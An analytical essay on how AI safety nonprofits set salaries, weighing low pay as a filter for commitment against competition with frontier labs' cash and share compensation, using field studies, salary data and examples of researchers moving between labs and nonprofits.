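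Better jobs elsewhere raise both bonuses. If the first worker's outside option is good enough that he needs a $500,000 bonus, the second needs $300,000. When companies become richer, a nonprofit still gets a discount on committed staff, but it has to pay them more than before.

Besley and Ghatak's model gives little support to using low pay as a filter, because they assume that employers can already see who is motivated and that all workers are equally able. In the model, workers sort themselves by mission and lower pay results from a good match, so cutting pay would not help a nonprofit find better matches.

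### One hundred candidates

Low pay is an imperfect filter for commitment, because some uncommitted candidates still accept and some committed ones decline. Suppose there are 100 able candidates, of whom 50 are committed. At low pay, 60% of the committed and 20% of the others would accept a job, so the nonprofit would get 40 people, of whom 30 (75%) are committed. At high pay, 90% of the committed and 80% of the others would accept, so it would get 85 people, of whom 45 (53%) are committed. In this example, higher pay brings in 15 more committed people, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

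Which is better depends on how well the nonprofit can otherwise tell committed applicants from the others. The table adds a weak interview, which 60% of the committed and 40% of the others pass, and a good work trial, which 80% of the committed and 20% of the others pass. It assumes that the nonprofit hires everyone who passes and would accept the job. The last column compares the harm done by one uncommitted hire with the good done by one committed hire.

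| Check | Hired at low pay | Hired at high pay | Low pay is better if the harm is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 committed, 10 others | 45 committed, 40 others | Half the good |
| Weak interview | 18 committed, 4 others | 27 committed, 16 others | Three-quarters of the good |
| Good work trial | 24 committed, 2 others | 36 committed, 8 others | Twice the good |

Without any check, high pay adds 15 committed people and 30 others. This reduces the total good done only if each of the others undoes more than half of what a committed colleague achieves. After a good trial, high pay adds 12 committed people and six others, and the total falls only if each of the six does more than twice as much harm as a committed colleague does good. If uncommitted staff do useful work, high pay produces more good at every level of checking, though the nonprofit must still decide whether the extra good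 is worth the extra salaries.

Accepting low pay is itself a test that 60% of committed people and 20% of the others pass. The good trial stops as many of the others and loses fewer of the committed people. A nonprofit that pays well and runs the trial therefore ends up with more committed staff and fewer others (36 and eight) than one that relies on low pay alone (30 and ten).

The number of vacancies matters too. If the nonprofit has only 20 posts and fills them at random from those who accept, it gets 15 committed people at low pay and about 11 at high pay. With a good trial, it gets about 18 at low pay and about 16 at high pay. A small nonprofit that isn't growing benefits less from a large pool of candidates, unless they differ in ability and it can pick the best.

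### How much harm could uncommitted staff do?

James Özden thought lower salaries could do a lot to select for commitment. In a June 2022 post, he worried about effective altruist organisations regularly paying more than $150,000, or more than about 120% of the market rate. He tentatively suggested capping pay at 80% of the for-profit rate, with the percentage falling as salaries rose. He was not arguing for low pay, and someone who could earn $200,000 at a company might still get $120,000.

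Özden argued that most jobs in a small organisation involve judgement about what to do next. A less committed researcher may choose the most stimulating question over the most important one, and a less committed operations manager may hire similar people, which compounds the change in values. He had once seen two less committed people disrupt the work of ten and almost drive out the strongest staff, though such conflicts can have many causes. He also passed on a suggestion from Sam Hilton that high pay could put off the most committed candidates, because a well-paid job will attract other good people and the committed candidates would add less by taking it.

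Özden accepted that it might be worth giving up some commitment if AI was going to become extremely dangerous soon. Many people in AI safety believe it will, so his argument is weaker for their organisations than for most charities.

Ben Kuhn worried about worse people than Özden did. In *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics*, he argued that a movement losing half its money to grift would lose more than half its effectiveness. He reasoned that people who want only money and power tend to rise because they put all their effort into getting them. They also hide information that would expose them, and honest colleagues leave. Kuhn expected grift to approach 100% without countermeasures. His evidence was thin, mostly remarks he had heard about how easily people could get funding by saying the right words. One reader replied that funders turned down many applicants and that anyone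 who wanted a second grant would have to show results.

Kuhn was writing about funding in general, and a salary is harder to get by fraud than a grant because a manager sees an employee's work every week. Low pay is also a poor defence against people who want power. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* describes the appeal of lucrative, powerful jobs as "a corruption of my spirit". A nonprofit that advises governments or inspects frontier labs offers influence at any salary, and an ambitious person might take a pay cut to get it.

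### Work that is hard to check

Commitment matters most where an employer can't easily tell good work from bad. Suppose an evaluator has a week to look for dangerous abilities in a new model and reports that there are none. The report may look the same whether the evaluator tried everything or stopped on Wednesday. An evaluator who hopes to work for the model's developer has a reason to stop early. A director can repeat some of the tests, but repeating all of them would mean paying for the work twice.

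Holly Elmore, who later led the campaign group PauseAI US, defended costly signals for this reason. She argued that when results are visible, nobody needs to know whether the people who produced them are virtuous. But a plan to improve the long-term future involves thousands of judgement calls, and its results may come too late for anyone to act on them, so the character of the person in charge may be the best evidence available. Elmore compared people who refuse to signal virtue to a food company that stops testing its products, leaving customers unable to tell whether the food is safe.

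Elmore's main example was veganism, which takes planning and regular social sacrifice. She thought it showed that people act on their beliefs, even if it turns out not to be the best way to help animals. But she was eating dairy when she wrote this, as part of a moral trade, an agreement in which each side does something the other values. She regretted losing the signal. A researcher can face the same conflict over pay. Taking a full salary and spending it on childcare may allow longer hours on safety research, but it looks less dedicated to outsiders than a pay cut.

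A reader warned that costly signals can also get out of control, citing China's Cultural Revolution, when people proved their loyalty by attacking supposed enemies. A nonprofit faces a much milder danger, that staff will compete over who can live on the least money.

### What else does a pay cut measure?

Schubert thought willingness to work for less was a poor guide to the kind of commitment effective altruist organisations need. He argued that many highly committed people would refuse a low salary, while many people from the wider charity world would accept one without caring much about finding the most effective way to help. Özden found the second group hard to imagine, reasoning that few people who care about climate change would choose to work on AI safety for the same money. Schubert's impression was that a fair number of applicants had only a shallow understanding of effective altruism.

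He cited research he had worked on, led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, that measured two traits in the general population. "Expansive altruism" is a willingness to give resources to others, including distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus" is a willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. The correlation between them was about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who are above average in altruism are also above average in effectiveness-focus, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. A nonprofit that used low pay to select for generous staff would therefore get staff who were only slightly more focused on effectiveness.

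Another reader pointed out that 0.24 is a respectable correlation for personality research, and that the two questionnaires are unsuited to this purpose. The researchers had chosen questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which could make the correlation too high or too low. An older measure of impartial concern for others correlated at 0.39 with effectiveness-focus, which would raise the 58% to about 63%. Neither study sampled job applicants or measured willingness to take a pay cut. Özden was partly persuaded, and said he had been treating willingness to work for less and commitment to effective altruism as the same thing.

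A better argument for the filter, raised by someone else, is that applicants can more easily learn what to say in an interview as effective altruism becomes better known. Accepting less money is harder to fake, so it may be useful as a second piece of evidence, even if a weak one.

Differences in personal finances weaken the evidence further, because people with savings, a well-paid partner or no children can accept a low salary more easily, however much they care. Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates are financially comfortable, and half of those 50 are committed. The numbers below match the earlier example, in which 30 committed people and ten others accept low pay.

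| Candidates | Number | Accept low pay |
|---|---|---|
| Committed and comfortable | 25 | 22 |
| Committed, not comfortable | 25 | 8 |
| Others, comfortable | 25 | 8 |
| Others, not comfortable | 25 | 2 |

Of the 40 people who accept, 30 are committed and 30 are financially comfortable, so the low salary selects for wealth as strongly as for commitment. It also drives away 20 committed people, 17 of whom are short of money. This is unfair to them and deprives the nonprofit of staff it wanted.

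People also accept low pay because they like the job, so an employer can't tell from pay alone whether a candidate is like Ben, the policy researcher who enjoys his work, or Ana, who makes a real sacrifice. Carla gives up no money, so her pay doesn't show how committed she is, and she could be more committed than either of them. A commenter on *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods* added that employers who make up for low pay with status or flexible hours attract people who especially value those things. The commenter also said that experienced candidates would probably prefer the money.

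People who sincerely sacrifice pay may still have bad judgement. Schubert worried more about people fooling themselves into thinking their projects were effective than about people gaming the system, and he doubted that those who accept less pay are much less prone to this self-deception. They could be more prone to it, because a researcher who has given up $170,000 a year for a project has a strong motive to believe that the project matters.

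### A small test of the filter

In *Selection Benefits of Below-Market Pay in Social-Mission Organizations*, Chen, Pesch and Wang (2020) tested directly whether lower pay selects for commitment, though with very small sums. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and offered each a choice of two jobs counting letters in boxes of random text. One job paid $1.00. The other paid either $0.80 or $1.20 and also earned the American Cancer Society five cents for each puzzle solved, up to $2.

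Of the 141 people offered $0.80 for the charity job, 38% took it, compared with 84% of the 49 people offered $1.20. Those who took the job at $0.80 said the charity mattered more to them, averaging 5.0 out of 7 against 4.4. They also solved more puzzles, 19.1 against 16.4, although chance could plausibly explain that difference. The gap was clearer in a second version with more people, where a charity job paying $0.80 also attracted more productive people than one paying $1.00, the same as the rival job. When the researchers assigned people to the charity job at random, they solved an average of 16.5 puzzles at both pay levels. The lower pay had therefore changed who took the job but had no effect on how hard they worked.

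In another experiment, people who had chosen the charity job played a game in which each could cooperate with a partner or take a larger bonus at the partner's expense. They knew that their partner had also chosen the charity job at the same pay. About 82% of those on low pay cooperated, compared with about 70% of those on equal or higher pay. The low-paid players thought better of their partners' motives and so expected them to cooperate. If this also happens in offices, shared sacrifice could make colleagues trust each other more, a benefit that good hiring might not provide.

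These results are good evidence that the filter exists. But they involve a trade-off between quality and numbers, as with the 100 candidates. Per person offered the choice, the $1.20 job produced 13.7 solved puzzles and the $0.80 job produced 7.3. Each solved puzzle cost about seven cents in wages in the $1.20 job and four cents in the $0.80 job.

The experiment also removed most of the conditions that make low pay an unreliable filter. Everyone had the same outside option of $1.00, almost anyone can afford to lose 20 cents, and counting letters takes more patience than talent. Chen, Pesch and Wang warn that low pay may attract less skilled people who have few alternatives, and may not work for people who need the money to live on. They also cite evidence that interviews are a poor way to judge values, which suggests that many nonprofits' checks are closer to the weak interview than to the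 good work trial.

### Health workers in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues studied a much more important job. In 2010 Zambia's government set out to recruit two health workers for each of 167 rural communities in 48 districts. The workers would visit families, give basic care and refer people to clinics. Officials feared that presenting the job as a government career would attract people who cared less about the community.

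The researchers randomly chose half of the districts to display a poster about career prospects, including the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other districts stressed service to the community. Neither poster mentioned pay. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work would reflect who had applied.

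To check that this had worked, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards describing the benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others. After the training, the difference had disappeared.

The career poster attracted applicants who were on average more talented but, as officials had feared, less concerned with helping others. The most talented applicants, though, were equally public-spirited in both groups of districts, and the selection panels mostly chose talented people. Recruits from the career districts were therefore more talented and just as keen to help. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

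Ashraf and colleagues explain this by noting that more able people have better outside options. Suppose nobody would give up more than $100,000 a year to work for an AI safety group. If the group pays $200,000, a researcher who could earn $210,000 elsewhere needs to care only a little about the mission to apply, but one who could earn $300,000 must care as much as anyone does. If the salary rises to $250,000, the second researcher needs to care only half as much, so applicants of that ability become less committed on average. But researchers who could earn $350,000 will now apply too, if they are among the most committed. An employer that hires the most able applicants therefore gets better people at the higher salary, and they are as committed as those it would have hired at the lower one.

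### Health promoters in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found less encouraging evidence for employers who want to pay more. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women in Ugandan villages as health promoters, a new job that combined giving health advice with selling products. Deserranno varied the figure for monthly earnings that women in 315 new microfinance groups heard. One experiment measured what 6,845 women thought of the job, and another tracked which of 4,863 potential candidates applied.

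In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But women who heard the higher figures thought the job would do less good for the community, and the most public-spirited of them were less likely to apply. The most public-spirited recruits tended to stay longer and perform better. On a World Bank blog, Deserranno explains that when people know little about a job, they use the pay to guess what it is like. High pay can suggest that the work is hard, unpleasant or commercial.

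### Why the results differ, and what carries over

In both studies, the average applicant cared less about helping others when the job offered greater personal rewards. In Zambia, the best applicants were still just as public-spirited, but in Uganda, BRAC lost some of its best candidates.

Part of the explanation is probably what each offer implied about the work. A Ugandan woman who heard that a health promoter could earn a lot might conclude that the job was mostly about sales, whereas a career in Zambia's health service still sounds like helping patients. The Zambian job also required twelve years of schooling, which only 4.4% of the local population had, and the panels gave a lot of weight to talent. Attracting very able applicants is less of an advantage to an employer that values talent less. The rewards also differed, since Ashraf and colleagues advertised a possible future career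 and Deserranno advertised earnings. Unlike the Mexican wage experiment, which found no noticeable loss of motivation, neither study varied a fixed salary.

The Ugandan problem should be smaller at a well-known AI safety group. Anyone considering METR can read its evaluations instead of guessing from the salary whether the work is useful. A new organisation with a vague name and a $400,000 advertisement may look more like a company, so it would help to explain where the money comes from and why it pays so much. Hilton's suggestion also depends on what candidates infer from pay, since they may take a high salary as a sign that many other people want the job. If the nonprofit has nobody else for the post, it can tell good candidates so.

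The Zambian explanation fits machine learning engineers well, because frontier labs pay the best ones far more than any nonprofit does. Someone who turns down $500,000 to earn $250,000 at a nonprofit probably has a strong reason, though it is sometimes a dislike of labs or a wish to publish. The explanation is less convincing for policy researchers and philosophers, whose outside pay is a poor guide to how good they would be at AI safety work. Raising their salaries could attract less committed people without attracting more capable ones.

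Performance could also be measured in both field studies. Ashraf and colleagues could count household visits and weigh children. An AI safety group that pays more and hires less committed evaluators may not notice for years, so it has more reason than Zambia's health ministry to test candidates carefully before hiring them. For instance, it could give them a paid trial task with a tempting shortcut and check afterwards who took it.

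## Competing with frontier labs for staff

METR can nearly match frontier labs' salaries, but it has no shares to offer, and shares make up most of what the labs pay.

### Salaries and shares at the labs

Shares made up most of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to filings for its stock-market listing. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, reports that the company spent more than $1.7 billion on its 5,300 staff that quarter, including $1.1 billion in shares. The rest went on salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the total at $107,000 per worker each month. Staff costs were nearly as high earlier in the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a figure of $3.152 billion for the first half, or nearly $1.6 billion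 a quarter.

OpenAI's British subsidiary, which files its own accounts, employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on shares, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). For OpenAI as a whole, Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $1.5 million in shares per employee in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, that is about six times what Google's staff received before the company went public.

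| Average per person, per year | Cash pay | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $453,000, including benefits and payroll tax | $830,000 | $1.28 million |
| OpenAI's British subsidiary, 2025 | £794,000 | £1.53 million | £2.3 million, including pensions and other benefits |

Shares account for about 65% of the cost at both. The averages are only a rough guide to what a typical safety researcher gets, because they cover salespeople as well as researchers and a few very large packages can raise them, especially among only 110 people.

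A lab usually grants a new employee a fixed number of shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Suppose an engineer gets $1.2 million of shares over four years, or $300,000 a year. If the share price rises fivefold before the engineer sells, each year's shares sell for $1.5 million. Company accounts normally use the value on the day of the grant, so people who joined Anthropic early have received far more than the table suggests. The price can also fall. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) adds that an employee's gain from stock options at a startup depends on the options' terms and on whether the employee can sell the shares.

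A charity has no owners, so it has no shares to give staff, and the law forbids it to pay out profits to insiders. It must raise all staff pay in cash from donors. A lab can issue new shares to staff without spending cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Labs can also afford higher cash pay. 杨 reports that staff costs took only 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

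The pay gap has grown with the industry. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* gives an estimate of about $345,000 for DeepMind's staff cost per employee in 2014, when Google bought it. Anthropic's is now nearly four times as high. A director who last checked lab pay a few years ago may be relying on badly outdated figures.

### OpenAI's years as a nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to compete with Google and Facebook for leading researchers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Wired in 2016 that he had made offers to ten researchers and nine had accepted. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, said large companies had offered him two or three times what he thought he was worth. He found the offers "borderline crazy", and they made him more eager to join OpenAI.

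Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders used pay as well as the mission to keep the founding team. On the day of the launch, Sam Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman wrote the following February that OpenAI had raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and, in return, had asked the founding team to promise to ignore counteroffers.

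Brockman also listed what some of these people could earn elsewhere. DeepMind had offered one founding researcher $250,000 in total, while Facebook had told Zaremba he could get about $1.25 million. OpenAI's $275,000 was a large sacrifice for Zaremba but hardly any for his colleague. New recruits were to get $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus, which they could take as shares in SpaceX or in the startup investor Y Combinator. This was a clever way for a nonprofit to offer shares. However, an evaluator that gave its staff shares in the labs it tests would have a conflict of interest.

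Brockman asked whether OpenAI should offer more to two candidates. Ian Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google. Andrew Tulloch, who earned $800,000 as an engineer at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Musk replied that OpenAI should go higher and do whatever it took to get the best people. Goodfellow joined in March 2016, but Tulloch did not join until 2023.

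In 2016, OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million, Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel $425,000 for about half a year of work. Cade Metz reported these figures, which included signing bonuses, in the New York Times in 2018, based on OpenAI's tax return. Together they made up roughly two-fifths of OpenAI's spending on staff that year, when it had 52 employees. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers of several times as much elsewhere.

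The nonprofit OpenAI competed for staff with far richer companies. It came close to matching Google's pay for Goodfellow, but he went back to Google in 2017. Sutskever, who had given up much more pay, stayed until 2024. Two cases prove little, but a high salary may help recruit someone without keeping them for long.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm whose investors and employees could earn a limited return. Its leaders gave two main reasons: they needed billions of dollars, largely for computing power, and they wanted to attract staff by offering shares, as startups do. The first reason was probably the stronger, because OpenAI had spent only about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017 and no plausible donor would have paid for the computing power it now wanted. Safety nonprofits that test or study models do not have to train the largest ones, so they can avoid that expense, but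 they still have to compete for staff with labs that offer shares.

### Who chooses which employer?

*Competition for Talent when Firms' Mission Matters* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2019) models a nonprofit and a for-profit company that compete for the same workers. Workers have either high or low ability and differ in how much they value working for the nonprofit's mission. Neither employer can see a worker's ability or motivation, so each offers a choice of contracts that pay more for more work. High-ability workers find extra work less of a burden, so they choose the more demanding contracts.

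A worker joins the nonprofit if the mission is worth more to them than what they lose by turning down the company. Suppose there are 100 able researchers and 100 less able ones, and the value they place on the mission is spread evenly from $0 to $200,000 a year. The company pays able researchers $400,000 and the others $200,000, while the nonprofit pays them $250,000 and $150,000. For simplicity, assume the work is equally hard at both.

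| | Pay lost by joining the nonprofit | Number who join it | Average value they place on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able researchers | $150,000 | 25 | $175,000 |
| Less able researchers | $50,000 | 75 | $125,000 |

The nonprofit gets few of the able researchers, but those it gets care a great deal. The average salary is $350,000 at the company and $175,000 at the nonprofit. The nonprofit's staff would earn an average of $250,000 at the company, so they give up $75,000 on average. The other $100,000 of the gap arises because the company's staff are more able on average. Someone who saw only the two average salaries might mistake the whole $175,000 gap for sacrifice.

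Barigozzi and Burani find this pattern when the company has the competitive advantage, for instance because it earns more from each worker's output. When the nonprofit has the advantage, it attracts a larger share of able workers than of less able ones, and it may pay more than the company. Competition for talent raises salaries at both. If one employer's advantage is large, the other demands more work from its able staff than is efficient. It does this to deter less able workers, who would otherwise be tempted by the contract it must offer to attract able ones.

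The result depends on what motivates people. In an earlier model by Burani and Barigozzi (2014), workers can sort themselves by motivation alone, so the nonprofit gets its share of talent. The 2019 paper attributes such a result to a different kind of motivation, in which workers value their own contribution to the mission. That probably describes many safety researchers better than pride in their employer does. But these researchers will also consider where they could contribute more, which might be at a lab.

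Both models assume that only one employer has a mission, which is a poor description of AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly. Suppose a researcher would value safety work at a nonprofit at $160,000 a year and the same kind of work at Anthropic at $120,000. The nonprofit's $40,000 advantage would not make up for a pay gap of $150,000. A researcher who thinks Anthropic makes the world more dangerous would accept a far larger pay cut to work at the nonprofit. The discount a nonprofit can expect from safety researchers therefore depends heavily on what they think of the labs.

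*Workers’ Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors* (Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer, 2025) models organisations that choose whether to have a mission before they compete for staff. In the model, a mission raises costs but attracts more motivated workers. Profit-seeking companies therefore have a reason to adopt one, and nonprofits cannot expect to be the only employers whose mission attracts staff.

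### Moves in both directions

Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, at the end of October 2025 after almost seven years of research on the risks of AI. He went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He announced the move and answered the main objections to it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

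In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith writes that he thought he was unusually well suited to the job and wanted to see how a lab worked after years of writing about AI from a distance. He saw the money as a danger, because he might come to rely on the salary or hesitate to harm the value of his shares. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave. If this account is right, a nonprofit that offered him a lab's pay would probably not have changed his mind.

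Carlsmith put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no lab had an adequate plan for preventing this. He still believed that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also accepted that it may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could make people think alike and discourage criticism of the company. He joined the company anyway because he thought this particular job was better done there.

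Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very advanced AI, left the company in October 2024. He said publicly that reviews of OpenAI's publications made it hard to write about everything he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial interest. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs.

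Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in 2026. People who make that move may now lose less access to the labs' models than they would have in the past. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, whether or not its rivals do.

The best case for joining a lab is that its staff decide how its models behave and whether to release them. A safety technique does little good if no lab adopts it, and employees can push for its adoption. Carlsmith adds that labs are well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation. Lab employees can also donate shares. An Anthropic employee who received the average of $830,000 a year in shares, pledged a quarter of them and got an equal match from the company would direct about $415,000 a year to charity, enough to pay for a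 researcher at many nonprofits.

Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, and Ryan Kidd of MATS have argued that a senior post at a nonprofit or in government can matter more than another one at a lab. A senior researcher who joins METR's staff of 35 can start a new line of work and train several juniors, in a post that might otherwise stay empty. At a lab with hundreds of applicants, the next-best candidate may be nearly as good. Donations from a lab salary also matter less while funders have more money than they can place. The argument is much less convincing for junior people, who may learn faster at a lab, and for the few jobs, such as Carlsmith's, that exist only there.

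### What would it cost to close half the gap?

Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers and spends $300,000 a year on each, including benefits and payroll tax. If each could get an average Anthropic package costing $1.28 million, the difference would be about $980,000 per researcher. The table separates cash from shares.

| What the nonprofit adds | Extra cost per researcher | Extra cost for ten |
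|---|---|---|
| Half the cash difference | $77,000 | $0.8 million |
| All the cash difference | $153,000 | $1.5 million |
| Half the whole difference | $490,000 | $4.9 million |
| All the whole difference | $980,000 | $9.8 million |

Closing half the gap between nonprofit and lab pay would raise the payroll by $4.9 million, from $3 million to $7.9 million. A large funder could afford this, since Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood would cover the extra cost for seven years. The nonprofit could instead spend the $4.9 million on 16 more researchers at $300,000 each, if it could find them. Matching the lab's pay completely would also trigger a special US tax on nonprofit pay above $1 million.

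Closing half the gap is an awkward target because researchers who stay would still give up $490,000 a year. The raise would change the decision only for people who value the nonprofit job at between $490,000 and $980,000 a year. Those who value it more would stay without a raise, and those who value it less would leave even with one. If two of the ten researchers are in that range and the nonprofit could not replace them, keeping each one costs $2.75 million a year. If five are, it costs $1.28 million each, the same as an average employee at Anthropic.

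These sums use the accounting cost of the shares, but a candidate may value the shares differently. Someone who fears a crash, or cannot sell for years, might count a dollar of shares as 60 cents. To that person, the average Anthropic package is worth about $950,000, and the gap shrinks by a third. A candidate who expects the share price to triple would consider the nonprofit's raise negligible.

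Nonprofits would have to match labs' pay only if most of the people they want could get a lab offer, would accept it and would choose mainly on total pay. Many policy researchers and operations staff couldn't get an offer, and people who object to lab work on principle wouldn't accept one. Carlsmith and Brundage gave reasons other than pay for their choices. But Tulloch's hesitation in 2016 shows that money matters to some of the best candidates. People who turn down a nonprofit over pay rarely write publicly about it, so public statements probably understate how much pay matters.

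Matching the labs' cash pay is a more sensible goal for the few technical posts where candidates have lab offers. It costs less than a third as much as closing half the whole gap, and it removes a common practical obstacle. Goodfellow told Brockman that money was not his main motive, but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. A salary can make that possible even if it leaves the candidate far poorer than a lab employee with shares. METR already does roughly this. The top of its advertised range for researchers is $503,000, which is more than Anthropic spends in cash on the average employee.

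### Compute, independence and freedom to publish

Globes reports that AI researchers in Israel often choose employers for the problems they would work on, what they could learn from colleagues and the computing power available. A nonprofit can buy computing power, and the $490,000 needed to close half of one researcher's pay gap would rent about 22 high-end chips around the clock for a year at $2.50 an hour each. A lab has far more, but its safety researchers have to share it with product teams. Like the experiment budget in Handy and Katz's theory, the chips would appeal most to people who want to do the research.

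Some experiments need a lab's unreleased models, which a nonprofit can't get by renting hardware. Negotiating access to these models makes a nonprofit's jobs more attractive, and could help more than a raise. Evaluators embedded in a lab would have better access than most outsiders.

Freedom to publish may be worth a lot. The biologists in Stern's study accepted about a quarter less pay from employers that let them publish. A quarter of Anthropic's average package is $320,000, about a third of the gap in the example. The discount is probably smaller in AI safety, because labs publish much of their safety research and some let staff write freely in their own name. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval only to write about his work there, although he expected informal pressure and the demands of the job to limit his writing too.

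Nonprofit employees get no shares in their employer. This makes them slightly more independent, because the employer can't threaten to take shares away. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

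### Do evaluators who want lab jobs stay independent?

An evaluator at a nonprofit may hope to work one day for the lab whose model they are evaluating. If a lenient report would raise their chance of a lab job by ten percentage points, and the job would pay $980,000 a year more for three years, the report would be worth about $294,000 to them in expected extra pay. If the nonprofit closed half the pay gap, the figure would fall to $147,000, which is still a strong temptation, so higher pay alone can't make an evaluator independent.

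The closest evidence comes from credit rating agencies, whose analysts judge how likely borrowers are to repay and sometimes go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. But *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, which gives analysts who want those jobs a reason to rate accurately.

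Both incentives probably exist in AI. A lab's safety team may want to hire someone who found a dangerous flaw that its own staff had missed. The lab's managers may be less keen to hire someone whose report delayed a release. Lenient evaluations are also harder to expose than inflated ratings. A rating agency can eventually compare its ratings with defaults, but a missed danger in an AI model may come to light only after a disaster, or never.

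Staff hired from labs may have a conflict of interest, because they may still own shares in a company they now test. Selling the shares or staying off that company's evaluations would resolve this. Hiring nobody with lab experience would be worse, since few other people know how the labs work.

A nonprofit can require evaluators to tell their director when they start talking to a lab about a job, and to hand over any work on that lab's models the same day. This is simpler than banning them from joining a lab soon after testing its models. California courts won't enforce most noncompete agreements, which matters for METR because its main office is there, and a ban would make an already hard-to-fill job less attractive.

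## How organisations set pay, and whether it is fair to staff

A nonprofit that can't match a frontier lab's offer can base an employee's salary on what the person could earn elsewhere, what the job usually pays or what the person needs to live on. Organisations in and around effective altruism have tried all three, and the choice can change the same person's salary by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

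### A discount from industry pay

Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, bases pay on what people could earn in industry. When it advertised for staff in 2021, it offered 30% less than industry pay, with salaries starting at $150,000. Its head, Oliver Habryka, later described the rule as 70% of a conservative estimate of what the person would earn in a fairly similar industry job. In late 2024 the median salary was about $160,000. The average was higher, at about $190,000, because the chief technology officer earned roughly $300,000, down from over $400,000 before joining.

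Habryka doesn't think people should give up more than 30% of their pay to work at Lightcone, but he has given up far more himself. He estimated that his salary had averaged about $70,000, and said he kept it among the lowest in the organisation to show staff and donors that he was serious about the mission. He donated about $300,000 to keep Lightcone going at the end of 2023, and by late 2024 he had stopped taking a salary.

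The rule suits a team of software engineers better than a mixed one. Lightcone Infrastructure also competes for talent with employers outside industry, as a reader of its 2021 announcement pointed out. A philosopher who could earn $100,000 in industry would get $70,000 under the rule, and many AI safety groups would easily beat that.

### A salary for the role

80,000 Hours sets pay by role and location, and Hartmann says it benchmarks pay against other nonprofits. Its advertisement *People Operations Associate / Specialist* (2026) offered £78,091 to £100,831 in London and $111,295 to $143,704 in Washington, where pay was about 15% higher than for the same job done remotely elsewhere in the United States. Pay varies fairly little between jobs. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (summer 2026) listed London salaries from £78,000 for a production coordinator to £130,000 for someone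 to run the organisation's database of job candidates.

Staff can choose to take a lower salary. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* counts staff who did so between 2017 and 2025 as a single donor of £400,000 to £1 million. That is at most about 2% of the £45 million the organisation had received by January 2026.

*How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* (2023) describes the formula in Giving What We Can's pay calculator. The second pay band starts at the average income in Oxford, and each promotion adds 10%. Half of the base salary then rises or falls with the local cost of living. Staff get another £500 for each year of relevant earlier experience and £1,000 for each year at the organisation, up to £10,000.

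Suppose the average income in Oxford is £40,000. Three promotions raise the base to £53,240. In a city where living costs are 40% higher, the base becomes £63,888. Five years of earlier experience and two at Giving What We Can add £4,500, bringing the salary to £68,388.

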